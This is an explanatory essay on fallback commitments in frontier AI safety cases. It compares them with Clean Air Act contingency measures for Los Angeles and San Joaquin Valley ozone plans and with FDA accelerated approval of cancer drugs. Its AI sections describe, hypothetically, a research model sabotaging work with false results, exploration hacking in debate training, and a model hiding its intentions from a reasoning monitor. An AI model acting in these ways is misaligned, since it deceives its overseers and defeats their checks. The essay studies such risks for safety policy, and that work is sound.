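# Fallback commitments in AI safety cases that rely on unproven techniques

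## What a fallback commitment is and what it must specify

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and regulators of railways and petrochemical plants later required them too. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have recently adopted them. Their argument may depend on a safety method that nobody has yet shown to work at the required level, a problem railway operators seldom have.

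A fallback commitment is a developer's promise, made before approval, to take a stated measure if an unproven method fails. Other fields used such commitments first. The United States Clean Air Act, for example, provides for "contingency measures", which are controls held ready in case a clean-air plan falls short.

### What goes into a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe four components of a safety case in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. The objective is the claim the developer must establish, for example that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The argument breaks this claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and evidence such as test results supports the smaller claims. The scope specifies the model, users, safeguards and time period the case covers. The developer writes the case, an independent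 reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator then decides. The reviewer treats the system as unsafe until convinced otherwise by the argument, so the burden of proof lies with the developer.

The easiest safety argument to make for an AI model is that it is too weak to do serious harm, even if someone tries to misuse it. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues found reasonably well-established methods only for this "inability" argument. Once a model is too capable for the argument to hold, the developer must argue instead that safeguards contain the model, that it reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have checked it and found it safe. OpenAI came close to that point on cyberattacks in August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's own risk policy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training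 run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

Feakins and colleagues, who write from a safety engineering perspective, object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment, while safety cases in engineering run from the first design to decommissioning. In the AI cases they criticize, the developer tests the finished model, finds nothing wrong and concludes that it is safe. Such a case has no obvious place for a promise about what happens later, such as a fallback commitment. Buhl and colleagues want developers to track key metrics after deployment and to name in advance the events that call for an update to the safety case, such as a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions). Such an update revises the document but, unlike a fallback, doesn't change how the developer runs the system.

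### A case that rests on an unproven technique

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research. The model might sabotage the research by producing false results, and the work is too difficult for people to check easily. The company therefore trains the model through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and are rewarded according to a human's judgment of the exchange. The company then runs two copies of the model. An "oracle" copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. An agent copy does experiments in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and the company then resets the centre.

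The argument for safety has four steps:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well make mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the fraction small while the model is in use.
4. The setting can absorb that many mistakes.

The first step is the weak one, because a model might avoid certain winning arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. To rule this out, the developer needs an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up reward it could have had. Buhl and colleagues write that they do not know how to get such a guarantee. They list half a dozen early ideas, but do not think anyone can yet make a strong alignment argument from their sketch. In experiments so far, debate has improved judges' accuracy when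 the debaters have information that the judges lack, but the benefit has not carried over to settings where that gap is small or absent.

Company safety cases have a similar weak point. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases for reinforcement learning, one stage of training. These safety cases rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Alignment training and monitoring are both unsettled. During research, OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Monitoring depends on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If a model omits an intention to cheat from its written reasoning,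 the monitor has less evidence of it.

### If-then commitments and defence in depth

A fallback commitment closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that Holden Karnofsky describes in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it delays deployment or development until it does. In his main example, the "tripwire" is the ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model can do that, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly requires a system that reaches "High" capability to have sufficient safeguards before deployment.

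Such if-then rules take effect when a model gains a certain capability. A fallback applies later, when the developer has installed a safeguard and reviewers have accepted it, but it turns out not to work. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because developers' policies also set conditions for halting when mitigations are insufficient, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Such a halt works as a fallback if the shortfall comes to light after the developer has begun to rely on the mitigation. If the developer finds it earlier, halting is just an application of the if-then rule.

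OpenAI uses the term "defence in depth" for several layers of protection that operate at once, so that if one fails the others still prevent or limit harm. Defence in depth doesn't require anyone to act when a layer fails, whereas a fallback obliges the developer to act. A developer has reason to want both, because the layers may not be independent. If a model has learned to conceal its aims, alignment training has failed and any monitor that reads the model's reasoning is also less reliable. A developer that carries on with the remaining layers may then have much less protection than the safety case assumed.

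### The five parts of a fallback

A fallback has to specify the trigger, who judges whether the trigger has occurred, the measure, the deadline, and the penalty for not acting. For the debate example, a complete one might read as follows, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

> Each quarter an outside audit body picks twenty of the agent's research answers at random and redoes the work. If two or more contain a materially false result, the audit body notifies the developer in writing. Within 48 hours of the notice, the developer shuts down the agent copy, quarantines all results since the last clean audit, and restricts the oracle copy to questions whose answers staff can check for themselves. The agent copy stays off until a new safety case has passed review. For each day of delay, the developer forfeits a fixed share of a bond deposited with the regulator before deployment.

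Suppose the clause began instead with "if debate training proves inadequate". Staff find one false result in March and two in May, and each has its own explanation, such as a badly worded question or an odd dataset. Staff would not have to declare the training inadequate because of any single finding. A trigger also has to leave some margin. Karnofsky recommends a buffer for if-then commitments, so that the obligation starts when tests suggest the dangerous capability is near. A fallback commitment needs a buffer too, because false research results may already have shaped the next model by the time an audit catches them.

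If a commitment has a numerical trigger but names no judge, people will still dispute what "materially" means. The developer's research team may think the error in answer fourteen is trivial while an outside expert thinks it undermines the conclusion, and neither has the authority to settle it. In practice, the decision then falls to the people who run the system and want to keep it running. OpenAI's September guidelines make several senior executives the judges. Each should review the safety case and have a veto over the training run, as IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This is better than naming no judge, though all of these executives work for the developer.

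A fallback commitment that leaves out the measure only promises to "take appropriate action". The developer could honour it by adding another round of debate training, the technique that has just failed, while the agent carries on working. The commitment must name a measure that works without the failed technique. Switching from the agent copy to the oracle copy removes the ability to run code, but the same training produced both copies. If that training has failed, the oracle may be dishonest too and can still mislead the researchers who consult it, so the example restricts it to questions that staff can check.

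The deadline matters more for AI than for most technologies because the system does so much in a short time. In the debate sketch, one twelve-hour run replaces one to two weeks of human labour. If the developer took four weeks to "prepare an orderly transition" and the agent ran continuously, it would complete 56 runs, or roughly one to two years of a researcher's work, after the audit had found it unreliable. OpenAI has a much tighter rule for alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries. Help Net Security reports that the responsible teams are expected to pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. That rule has a trigger, a judge, a measure and a deadline, but the report mentions no penalty for missing the deadline.

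Without a penalty, the developer would lose something by stopping and nothing by breaking its commitment. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he thinks regulation will have to back them. He also describes "escape clauses", which let a developer drop its commitment if a competitor that has made none is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause may be reasonable for an early voluntary promise, but it releases the developer when it has the most to lose by keeping the promise. A company could also penalize its own staff. According to IT之家, OpenAI's guidelines would make the managers in charge of a training run answerable for the safety case and for incident response, including in their performance reviews. But the company would still decide whether to punish them for a delay that may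 have benefited it.

### Who has to prove what

The example is a failure-triggered fallback, which stays off until someone shows that the technique has failed. The developer could instead promise a success-released fallback, which stays on until the developer shows that the technique works. In that case, the developer would run only the restricted oracle at first and switch on the agent after showing that debate training works.

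The choice of trigger matters a great deal because realistic tests are imperfect. Suppose the safety case allows false results in 1 percent of answers, the true rate is 5 percent, and the auditors recognise every false result they see. If the agent is shut down only when a random sample of twenty answers contains two or more false ones, it will keep running after about 74 percent of audits, at five times the allowed error rate. Lowering the trigger to a single false result would raise the detection rate from 26 to 64 percent, but it would also shut the agent down in 18 percent of audits when the error rate is exactly the allowed 1 percent.

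Under the success-released version, the burden falls on the developer. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, it must check 299 randomly chosen answers and find no false results. Buhl and colleagues expect research tasks of this kind to take 5 to 15 days of human labour each. If checking an answer takes as long as producing one, the checks would take about 1,500 to 4,500 working days. The agent copy could not enter service until they were finished, even if the technique worked well.

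The success-released version keeps the burden of proof on the developer, where the safety case first put it. A failure-triggered fallback shifts that burden, after approval, to whoever suspects a problem, and it gives the developer a reason not to look very hard for one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes the success-released form for the whole industry. Progress past successive capability thresholds would require a demonstration that sufficient safeguards are in place, and the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on monitorability. The 30-minute rule combines the two forms. Training continues until an alert arrives, and then the activity stops unless the team can show that the alert was false.

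A failure is verifiable only if someone can prove it to an outside body that can impose a consequence. The developer's own researchers might study the model's internal workings and become convinced that it is holding back arguments in debates. Even if they are right, they cannot prove it to such a body, because their tools are experimental, the quarterly audits have found no problem, and outside experts interpret the same data differently. One reason for this gap between knowledge and proof is that, as Buhl and colleagues observe, developers have more and earlier information about their models than regulators do, and some of their tacit knowledge may be hard to convey even under disclosure rules. The auditor's private agreement with the researchers would not help if the regulator who holds the bond needs proof.

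A regulator can penalize only a failure that someone can verify, and the mathematics of enforcement depends on this restriction. The example therefore uses a count of false results in a sample instead of asking whether debate training "has failed". This count can miss the real failure, because if the model's false results are subtle enough, auditors who rework the answers will still pass them. A failure-triggered fallback then stays off even if the developer's own researchers know that the technique does not work. A success-released fallback would stay on in that situation only if the standard of proof required more than clean audits, such as the exploration guarantee that nobody yet knows how to produce.

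## Statute and case history: the Clean Air Act and Los Angeles smog

Congress wrote a fallback for unproven technology into the Clean Air Act in 1990, as section 182(e)(5). It concerns ozone, the main component of smog, which forms when nitrogen oxides (NOx) and volatile organic compounds (VOCs) react in sunlight. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for ozone, and a state with an area above a limit must submit a plan for meeting it by a deadline. Plans for the worst areas must include an "attainment demonstration", usually a computer model of the area's air, to show that the planned emission cuts will be enough. Like a safety case, the demonstration is an argument that needs a regulator's approval before anyone knows the outcome.

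The EPA classifies areas by the severity of their ozone problem, from Marginal to Extreme. Extreme areas have up to 20 years to meet the limit. The South Coast basin, which includes Los Angeles and has more than 17 million people, is classified as Extreme.

### How section 182(e)(5) works

The clause appears in the U.S. Code's *Plan submissions and requirements* and applies only to Extreme areas. It has five steps:

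1. The state submits a plan that counts on emission cuts from control technology that does not exist yet or still needs improvement.
2. The state shows that it does not need those cuts to meet the targets for the first ten years. The text counts the ten years from November 1990. For later ozone limits, EPA counts them from the date when it designated the area as over the limit.
3. The state makes an enforceable commitment to develop and adopt contingency measures in case the technology falls short.
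4. At least three years before the plan puts the new technology to use, the state submits the contingency measures themselves. Together with the rest of the plan, they must be large enough to meet the interim targets and the final deadline.
5. If the area misses a target or the deadline, EPA determines whether the cause was, "in whole or part", an inability to carry out the new-technology provisions. If it was, EPA must make the state implement the contingency measures as far as necessary.

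According to EPA's *Air Plan Disapproval; California; Los Angeles-South Coast Air Basin; 1997 8-Hour Ozone* (2024), the state must identify the measures that need more time, show that it could not have finished them by the time it submitted the plan, and give a schedule for completing them. EPA also reads "new technology" broadly, to include measures delayed by complex analysis or coordination among government agencies. A state can therefore use the clause when the technology is ready but political obstacles delay the measure.

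When EPA approves such a plan, the state has only promised to write fallback measures. The three-year lead gives EPA time to review the measures before the state needs them, and by then the state should have a better idea of whether the technology will be ready.

Section 182(e)(5) has no penalty of its own, so EPA has to use the Act's general sanctions for deficient plans. The first sanction begins 18 months after EPA issues a final disapproval of the contingency measures, and it raises the "offset" required for large factories. A company normally has to obtain cuts of 1.5 tons elsewhere for each ton that a new or expanded factory in an Extreme area will emit, and the sanction raises this to 2 tons. Six months later, the federal government withholds most highway funding. EPA must also write a federal plan for the area within 24 months of the disapproval. The state can avoid all of this by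 submitting a corrected plan in time. The sanctions depend on the quality of the plan rather than on whether the technology works, so a failure of the technology does not trigger them automatically.

### The ordinary contingency measures

The Act has a second, more widely used kind of contingency measure. Section 172(c)(9) requires plans for nearly all areas that exceed a pollution limit to include specific measures that take effect if the area misses an interim target or its deadline. A state that uses section 182(e)(5) must submit both kinds.

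| | Ordinary measures, section 172(c)(9) | New-technology measures, section 182(e)(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Due date | With the plan | Three years before the plan uses the technology |
| What the state has at approval | Finished measures | A commitment to write measures |
| Trigger | A missed target or deadline | A miss that EPA attributes at least partly to the new technology |
| Size | Not stated in the Act; EPA recommends about one year's progress | Enough, with the rest of the plan, to meet the targets and the deadline |
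| After the trigger | Measures take effect without further action by the state or EPA | EPA must order the state to implement them |

The new-technology measures could be much larger, but the ordinary ones are easier to put into effect because the state has already written the rule and nobody has to determine why the area failed.

Courts have mostly considered the ordinary measures, and the main dispute has been whether a state may count things it already does. In *Bahr v. EPA* (2016), about dust pollution around Phoenix, the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit) held that a measure already in force cannot be a contingency measure. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed in *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2021) when it reviewed EPA's national ozone rule. The Act's wording is measures "to be undertaken" if the area fails, which excludes measures the state has already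 taken. The same reasoning distinguishes a fallback, which begins only after a failure, from defence in depth, where every layer is already in place.

In the San Joaquin Valley, a farming region north of Los Angeles, EPA then tried another way of crediting existing controls. It approved a plan with a single contingency measure, far smaller than its guidance recommended, because it expected controls already in force to produce surplus emission cuts. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in *Association of Irritated Residents v. EPA* (2021). The court reasoned that since existing controls cannot be contingency measures, EPA could not use them to justify having hardly any contingency measures. EPA's *Approval of Clean Air Plans; San Joaquin Valley, California* (2026) quotes the court's objection that the agency could not approve a plan without robust measures "by assuming that they will not be needed".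 But the court did not set a minimum size, and it left EPA free to change its policy if it explained the change.

EPA changed the policy in December 2024. For ozone, its earlier guidance had recommended measures worth 3 percent of the area's VOC emissions in the base year, or an equivalent cut in NOx. The new guidance recommends "one year's worth of progress". To calculate it, the state takes the average yearly cut between the base year and the deadline, expresses it as a percentage of base-year emissions, and applies that percentage to the emissions that should remain at the deadline. If *B* is the emissions in the base year, *T* the projected emissions at the deadline and *n* the number of years between them, the recommended amount is

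(*B* − *T*) / (*n* × *B*) × *T*

Suppose an area emits 200 tons a day and has to get down to 100. The formula gives about 5.6 tons a day if it is a Serious area with 9 years to do so, and 2.5 if it is an Extreme area with 20 years. Community and environmental groups in the San Joaquin Valley objected that the areas with the worst air would have the smallest contingency measures, although the Act generally imposes stricter requirements on them. EPA replied that an area on a slower schedule probably has fewer feasible measures left, so a smaller amount is appropriate. That is a reasonable account of what such areas can manage, but it bases the size of the fallback on how many known options the state has left rather than on how much harm a failure would do.

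A state may fall short of even the recommended amount if it submits an "infeasibility demonstration" explaining why no further measures are technically and economically possible in the time available. The San Joaquin Valley later used this option.

### Los Angeles bets on new technology

In 1997 EPA set an ozone limit of 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. In 2004 it classified the South Coast basin as Severe under that limit, which left the basin ineligible for section 182(e)(5). California asked for an Extreme classification in 2007, and EPA granted it in 2010. The new classification set a deadline of 15 June 2024 and let California count on future technology under section 182(e)(5).

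California used the permission heavily. In the 2007 plan, which EPA approved in 2012, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) committed to cut NOx by 141 tons a day through defined measures and by another 241 tons a day through new technology, all by 2023. Unproven measures therefore made up 63 percent of the commitment. CARB also promised to submit contingency measures by 2020 to cover any shortfall.

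The 2016 plan set lower totals but depended even more on new technology. CARB committed to cut NOx by 113 tons a day, with 108 of those tons (96 percent) to come from "further deployment of cleaner technologies" in cars, trucks, aircraft, locomotives, ships and off-road equipment. EPA approved the plan in October 2019, accepting the new figures based on the older promise to submit contingency measures by 2020, then about three months away.

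The rising percentage shows that by 2019 almost all of the remaining commitment depended on the part of the plan that needed a fallback. It does not prove that section 182(e)(5) encouraged California to rely on unproven methods, because a state that adopts the easy measures first will be left with the difficult ones in any case.

California had also counted the new-technology cuts only toward the final deadline, not toward its interim targets. A shortfall in the technology would therefore not cause the area to miss an interim target, so nothing could trigger the fallback until the final deadline had passed.

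### The contingency plan of 2019

The South Coast Air Quality Management District, the local air regulator, adopted its contingency plan on 6 December 2019, and CARB submitted it to EPA on 31 December, just in time. The plan correctly stated that the law required the state to show either that it had already achieved the cuts it expected from future technology or that it had measures that could achieve the rest.

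The plan did neither. It set out a new way of reaching the same 108 tons a day:

- **Identified measures, 24–26 tons.** These included cleaner operations at ports and airports, cleaner commuter locomotives and an inspection programme for heavy trucks. The figure also included 4.2 tons from an accounting adjustment, because the state had earlier committed to more cuts from ships than it needed.
- **Additional funding, 15 tons.** The district wanted to pay owners to replace dirty vehicles and equipment early. It had estimated that this would take more than $1 billion a year, and it had $200–300 million. It hoped that the legislature would let it put a local sales tax on the ballot, which might raise $1.4 billion a year.
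- **Federal action, 67–69 tons.** The district assigned these cuts to sources that it said only the federal government could control effectively, such as ships, aircraft, locomotives, and trucks sold outside California.

The federal portion was 62 to 64 percent of the total. The district had reason to complain about these sources, because NOx emissions in the basin had fallen by 70 percent since 1997, but those from federally controlled sources had fallen by only 15 percent. California could not simply require ships and locomotives from other states to be cleaner. EPA (2025) attributes about 76 percent of NOx emissions across the South Coast and the San Joaquin Valley to mobile sources, and acknowledges that the state and the two districts had repeatedly asked for more federal action.

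Still, a fallback has to bind the party that promises it. The district had assigned more of the work to a third party, which had made no commitment, than to itself. The funding was almost as uncertain, since it depended on the legislature passing a bill and then on voter approval.

### EPA's objections and the withdrawal

The plan became complete by operation of law on 1 July 2020, and the Act gives EPA twelve months from then to decide. EPA proposed to disapprove the plan on 2 February 2024. By then, the year in which the state was supposed to achieve the cuts had ended, and the final deadline was four months away.

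EPA's first reason was that the plan contained no contingency measures. The plan listed things the state and others might do to achieve the 108 tons, some already under way and others neither developed nor enforceable, but nothing that would take effect if these efforts failed. EPA's second reason was that a state has no authority, under the Act or the Constitution, to assign its responsibilities to the federal government. EPA had taken this position on earlier South Coast plans since 1996, and CARB's staff had acknowledged in their report on the contingency plan that such assignments were not allowed.

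A state can also avoid the requirement for new-technology contingency measures by showing that it will meet the limit without new technology. California could not show this for the 1997 limit, but it had done so for an older ozone limit, measured over one hour, and EPA released it from the requirement for that limit in 2019. Section 182(e)(5) resembles a success-released fallback in that the state can end its obligation by proving that it no longer depends on the unproven part of the plan.

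EPA never finalized the disapproval. South Coast AQMD's *Contingency Measure Plan for 1997 Ozone Standard* (2024) describes months of meetings among the district, CARB and EPA, which led to a joint statement and a letter of intent from each agency listing specific actions to reduce emissions. The district and CARB then withdrew the 2019 plan. The district's understanding was that all three agencies intended to pursue the actions in their letters and that EPA would not start a sanctions clock.

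By withdrawing the plan, California replaced an enforceable commitment with statements of what its agencies intended to do, which did not satisfy the requirement to submit a plan. EPA had written that the state would have to submit contingency measures as long as its plan depended on new technology. The Act allows EPA to start a sanctions clock when a state fails to submit a required plan, so EPA could have acted against a missing plan as well as a bad one.

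It is unclear how much of the letters the agencies have carried out. EPA's 2025 briefing describes a joint workgroup, formed in March 2024, that was to assess strategies for meeting the 1997 limit and two stricter ones from 2008 and 2015. Section 182(e)(5) required the state to have much more than an assessment ready by 2020.

The air did not meet the 1997 limit. An area passes if the fourth-highest daily reading of each year, averaged over three years, is no higher than 0.084 parts per million at every monitor. In August 2024 EPA proposed to find that the South Coast had missed its deadline, based on readings from 2021 to 2023. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) shows averages of 0.095 at Glendora and 0.098 at Santa Clarita. EPA does not appear to have finalized the finding.

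If EPA did so, it would have no new-technology contingency measures to put into effect, because the state has never submitted any that EPA could approve. A final finding would still trigger fees, which section 185 of the Act requires large stationary polluters to pay in an Extreme area that misses its deadline. EPA approved the district's fee rule in *Air Plan Approval; California; South Coast Air Quality Management District*. Factories and refineries would pay the fees, although most of the missing cuts were supposed to come from vehicles, ships and aircraft.

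### The San Joaquin Valley: a fallback that took effect

The San Joaquin Valley, with about 4.3 million people, had the same 1997 limit and deadline. EPA did reach a final decision there. In its *Finding of Failure To Attain the 1997 8-Hour Ozone Standards* (September 2025), it determined from the 2021–2023 readings that the Valley had missed the limit. The 2022–2024 average, also available by then, was still too high at 0.088.

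The finding triggered an ordinary contingency measure that EPA had approved the year before. California's Smog Check programme normally requires owners to have their cars' emissions checked every two years, but it exempts cars eight or fewer model years old. The contingency measure shortens the exemption in the area concerned to seven years after a first missed target or deadline, and to six after a second. Inspectors then catch more cars with faulty emission controls, and the owners have to repair them.

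According to EPA's *Air Plan Revisions; California; Vehicle Inspection and Maintenance Contingency Measure* (2024), CARB must send a letter with the relevant postal codes to the state's vehicle and repair agencies within 30 days of the EPA finding that triggers the measure. The vehicle agency then reprograms its renewal system and sends notices to the newly affected owners 60 days before their registrations expire. The change starts on 1 January. If the finding comes too late in the year for the agency to prepare, the change starts the following January instead, and the full reductions can take up to two years. The Valley finding took effect on 27 October 2025, so such a delay was quite possible.

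The Smog Check measure is a much better fallback than the South Coast plan in most respects. An official finding based on monitor data triggers it. The state had already identified the agencies, legal authority and staff to carry it out, and the measure required no new technology or law.

The measure is too small. CARB estimates that it will cut NOx in the Valley by 0.112 tons a day and VOCs by half as much. EPA's new guidance recommends cutting NOx there by 5.0 tons a day and VOCs by 4.1, so the measure provides 2.2 percent of the recommended NOx cut. The old guidance would have recommended cutting 17.0 tons a day of NOx, or an equivalent mixture of NOx and VOCs, and the measure would provide less than 1 percent of that.

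The measure may even reduce the emission cuts the state gets elsewhere, because owners of exempt cars pay a fee that helps fund cleaner engines, and a shorter exemption means less money from that fee. When EPA proposed to approve the measure, it subtracted this possible loss from its estimate of the benefit. CARB argued that EPA should not have subtracted it.

### EPA accepts the small measure

In March 2026 EPA decided that the Smog Check measure, which CARB had submitted in November 2023, satisfied the requirement for the 1997 limit. EPA also ruled that the submission fulfilled an earlier commitment from CARB. When EPA approved the Valley's plan in 2012, it had relied on section 182(e)(5) and on CARB's commitment to submit contingency measures by 2020.

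Community and environmental groups argued that EPA was weakening the commitment. EPA answered that it could not be weakening it, because the commitment had never specified an amount. CARB had only promised measures that met the requirements of section 172(c)(9), which does not specify an amount either. EPA's reading is fair, but if the 2012 document had named a number of tons, EPA could not have accepted 0.112 without first changing the commitment.

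EPA also relied on the state's claim that no other feasible measures existed for the 1997 limit. The local air district had examined several ways to cut VOC emissions from dairies and feedlots. It calculated that year-round grazing for the Valley's dairy cows would need 3.1 million acres of irrigated pasture, far more than is available. Machines that turn manure into gas cost $7.5 million per project on average. A stricter threshold for repairing leaks in oil and gas equipment would have cost well over $300,000 per ton of VOC reduced.

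But the district's review had also found five more feasible contingency measures. The district committed to adopt them for the 2008 and 2015 ozone limits but chose not to for the 1997 limit. EPA accepted this choice and treated the five as unavailable. "No feasible measures" therefore meant that none were left after the state had assigned the feasible ones to other obligations.

The groups objected that section 172(c)(9) contains no exception for infeasible measures. They argued that Congress must have left one out deliberately, because it had written such exceptions into other parts of the Act. EPA acknowledged that the text has no explicit exception but declined to read it as requiring the impossible. Both positions have some force. A regulator cannot usefully order a measure that nobody knows how to carry out. But if a state can excuse itself by showing that it has run out of options,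 the fallback becomes weakest in the places that depend most on unproven technology, because they have the fewest proven options left.

EPA's argument that the cut was large enough to count is less convincing. In an earlier case about fine particles in the Valley, *Committee for a Better Arvin v. EPA* (2015), the Ninth Circuit had accepted EPA's view that a NOx cut of 0.62 tons a day was trivial. The groups pointed out that this cut, at 0.112 tons, was smaller. EPA replied that the comparison depends on context, because the 0.62 tons had been 0.2 percent of the 284.2 tons a day that the particle plan needed, while 0.112 tons is 2.2 percent of one year's recommended progress. The percentages are correct, but the first is a share of the entire cut that the area needed to meet a limit, while the second is a share of only a small part of such a cut.

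In January 2026, EPA approved the Valley's rule for collecting the section 185 fees that the 2025 finding had triggered. The district will use the money to pay for further emission cuts. These cuts may improve the air more than the Smog Check measure does, although Congress designed the fees as a charge for missing the deadline, not as a replacement for a failed technology. In its March decision, EPA said it expected to rule soon on the Valley's contingency plans for the 2008 and 2015 limits.

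### The clause as a fallback commitment

Of the five parts a fallback has to specify, section 182(e)(5) handles the trigger best. The regulator reads the air monitors, which measure the outcome the plan promised, and does not have to show that a technology is defective. The second finding, that new technology was at least partly responsible, could cause disputes in an area where new technology made up only a small part of the plan. In the South Coast, that finding would have been easy to make, since new technology accounted for 108 of the 113 tons. The trigger's main weakness was that it came too late, after a deadline the fallback was supposed to help the state meet.

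EPA, the judge in these cases, is an outside body with legal power, and most voluntary commitments have no such judge. But EPA was slow. It took four years to propose a decision on the South Coast's contingency plan, and it issued its finding for the Valley 15 months after the deadline. It can also extend deadlines, and in September 2025 it gave the Coachella Valley, the South Coast's neighbour, an extra year to meet the 1997 limit (EPA, 2025). Nor was EPA a neutral party in the South Coast. The district blamed federal inaction for much of the shortfall, so any finding about the cause would have been partly a finding about EPA.

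The clause is weakest in its requirements for the contingency measure, because it lets the state obtain approval first and write the measure years later, when the region already depends on the plan. By then an Extreme area has usually adopted most of the controls it can afford. A control already in force cannot serve as a contingency measure, and a control held in reserve does not reduce pollution in the meantime. EPA told commenters that existing truck rules and a planned pesticide rule could not serve as contingency measures for this reason.

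An AI developer can switch off or restrict a system indefinitely, an option that an air district lacks because a city cannot stop its trucks and ships for long. The Act requires emergency plans for episodes of very high pollution, which states write without regard to cost or feasibility, but the restrictions last only as long as the episode. The developer would lose its advantage if it copied the sequence in section 182(e)(5) and promised at approval to work out a fallback later. By then, its customers and staff might depend on the system, and it could argue, as California did, that no feasible measure remained.

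The clause sets a clear deadline for submitting the measures, and California met that deadline for the South Coast with a plan that contained no such measures. A submission deadline achieves little unless someone promptly checks what was submitted. The clause also does not say when the state must have the measures working after EPA orders them.

The sanctions are severe enough that the district cited them as a concern, and the threat of them brought the agencies into negotiations. But if EPA had issued a final disapproval, it would have had to write a federal plan within 24 months and find most of the missing emission cuts among the trucks, ships, locomotives and aircraft that California had been asking it to regulate. That probably gave EPA as much reason as the state to settle for letters of intent.

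## Outcome records: provisional drug approvals, bank capital triggers and carbon storage

The Clean Air Act has produced few cases, and the new-technology fallback for Los Angeles never took effect. Two other American schemes have produced many more cases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted provisional approval to about 200 cancer treatments, and between 2006 and 2010 a federal law on bank capital obliged regulators to act against 569 banks. There is also a single case from Western Australia, where a gas plant's carbon storage system fell short of its legal target. In the drug, bank and carbon storage schemes, a measured quantity triggers the fallback, so they can be compared on how long the measurement took, who supplied it and what the fallback achieved.

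### Cancer drugs on provisional approval

A company normally has to show that a new drug has a clinical benefit, such as longer life. Under accelerated approval, which FDA introduced in 1992 for serious conditions that lack good treatments, the company can instead rely on a surrogate measure, which for cancer is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. FDA must consider the surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, FDA can withdraw the approval. Each approval covers one use of the drug, called an "indication", so a company may lose one indication and keep selling the drug for others.

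Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, used public FDA data to identify 129 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023. Of these, 46 were approved by 2017 and had more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43 percent). The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without a demonstrated gain on either measure. Ten others had left the market, and seven were still provisional after a median of 6.3 years.

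The 43 percent could rise. According to Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024), seven of the confirmatory trials had no efficacy results yet, and the researchers left out other large studies that might have shown a benefit later. If all seven trials succeeded, the share would reach 59 percent.

The confirmatory trials often relied on surrogates too. Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues found across the whole period, 19 rested on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival (how long patients live without their cancer getting worse) and seven on tumour response. FDA made the remaining one despite a negative trial. A drug that shrinks tumours without prolonging life can therefore pass the confirmatory trial for the same reason it passed the original one. There is a case for accepting surrogates twice, because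 patients may value time without a growing tumour, and a survival benefit is hard to detect when patients in the comparison group later switch to the drug. But a fallback that depends on a second surrogate cannot detect the failure that made people worry about the first, which is that a drug may improve the surrogate without prolonging life.

Liu and colleagues also found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years. In the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), Liu welcomed the change because ineffective drugs now spend less time on the market. Some of the fall may be an artefact, since a drug approved in 2017 could not have been on the market for 9.9 years by 2023.

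*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) follows a newer cohort over a longer period, with 167 cancer indications approved between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 34 remained provisional, and 31 had been withdrawn after a median of 3.83 years. Twelve were withdrawn for lack of benefit, ten over concerns about safety or efficacy, and nine because confirmatory data were missing. In those nine cases, the company's failure to produce the evidence was enough for withdrawal, without proof that the treatment did not work.

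Withdrawal seems to take longer when the confirmatory trial has not begun by the time of approval. The median time to withdrawal was 7.31 years for those indications and 3.81 years for indications whose trial had begun. There were only 31 withdrawals and the ranges overlap widely, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Tibau and colleagues also found no firm link between an early trial and the eventual decision after correcting for multiple comparisons. Still, a trial that starts late will usually finish late, and the company can sell the drug in the meantime.

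FDA could avoid these delays by making every company complete its confirmatory trial first, as a success-released rule would require. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated what patients would have lost by waiting. It covered 90 indications approved from 2012 to 2020. About 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, took the drugs before FDA converted the approval or the indication left the market. Early access gave these patients an estimated 76,164 additional years of life, about five months each on average.

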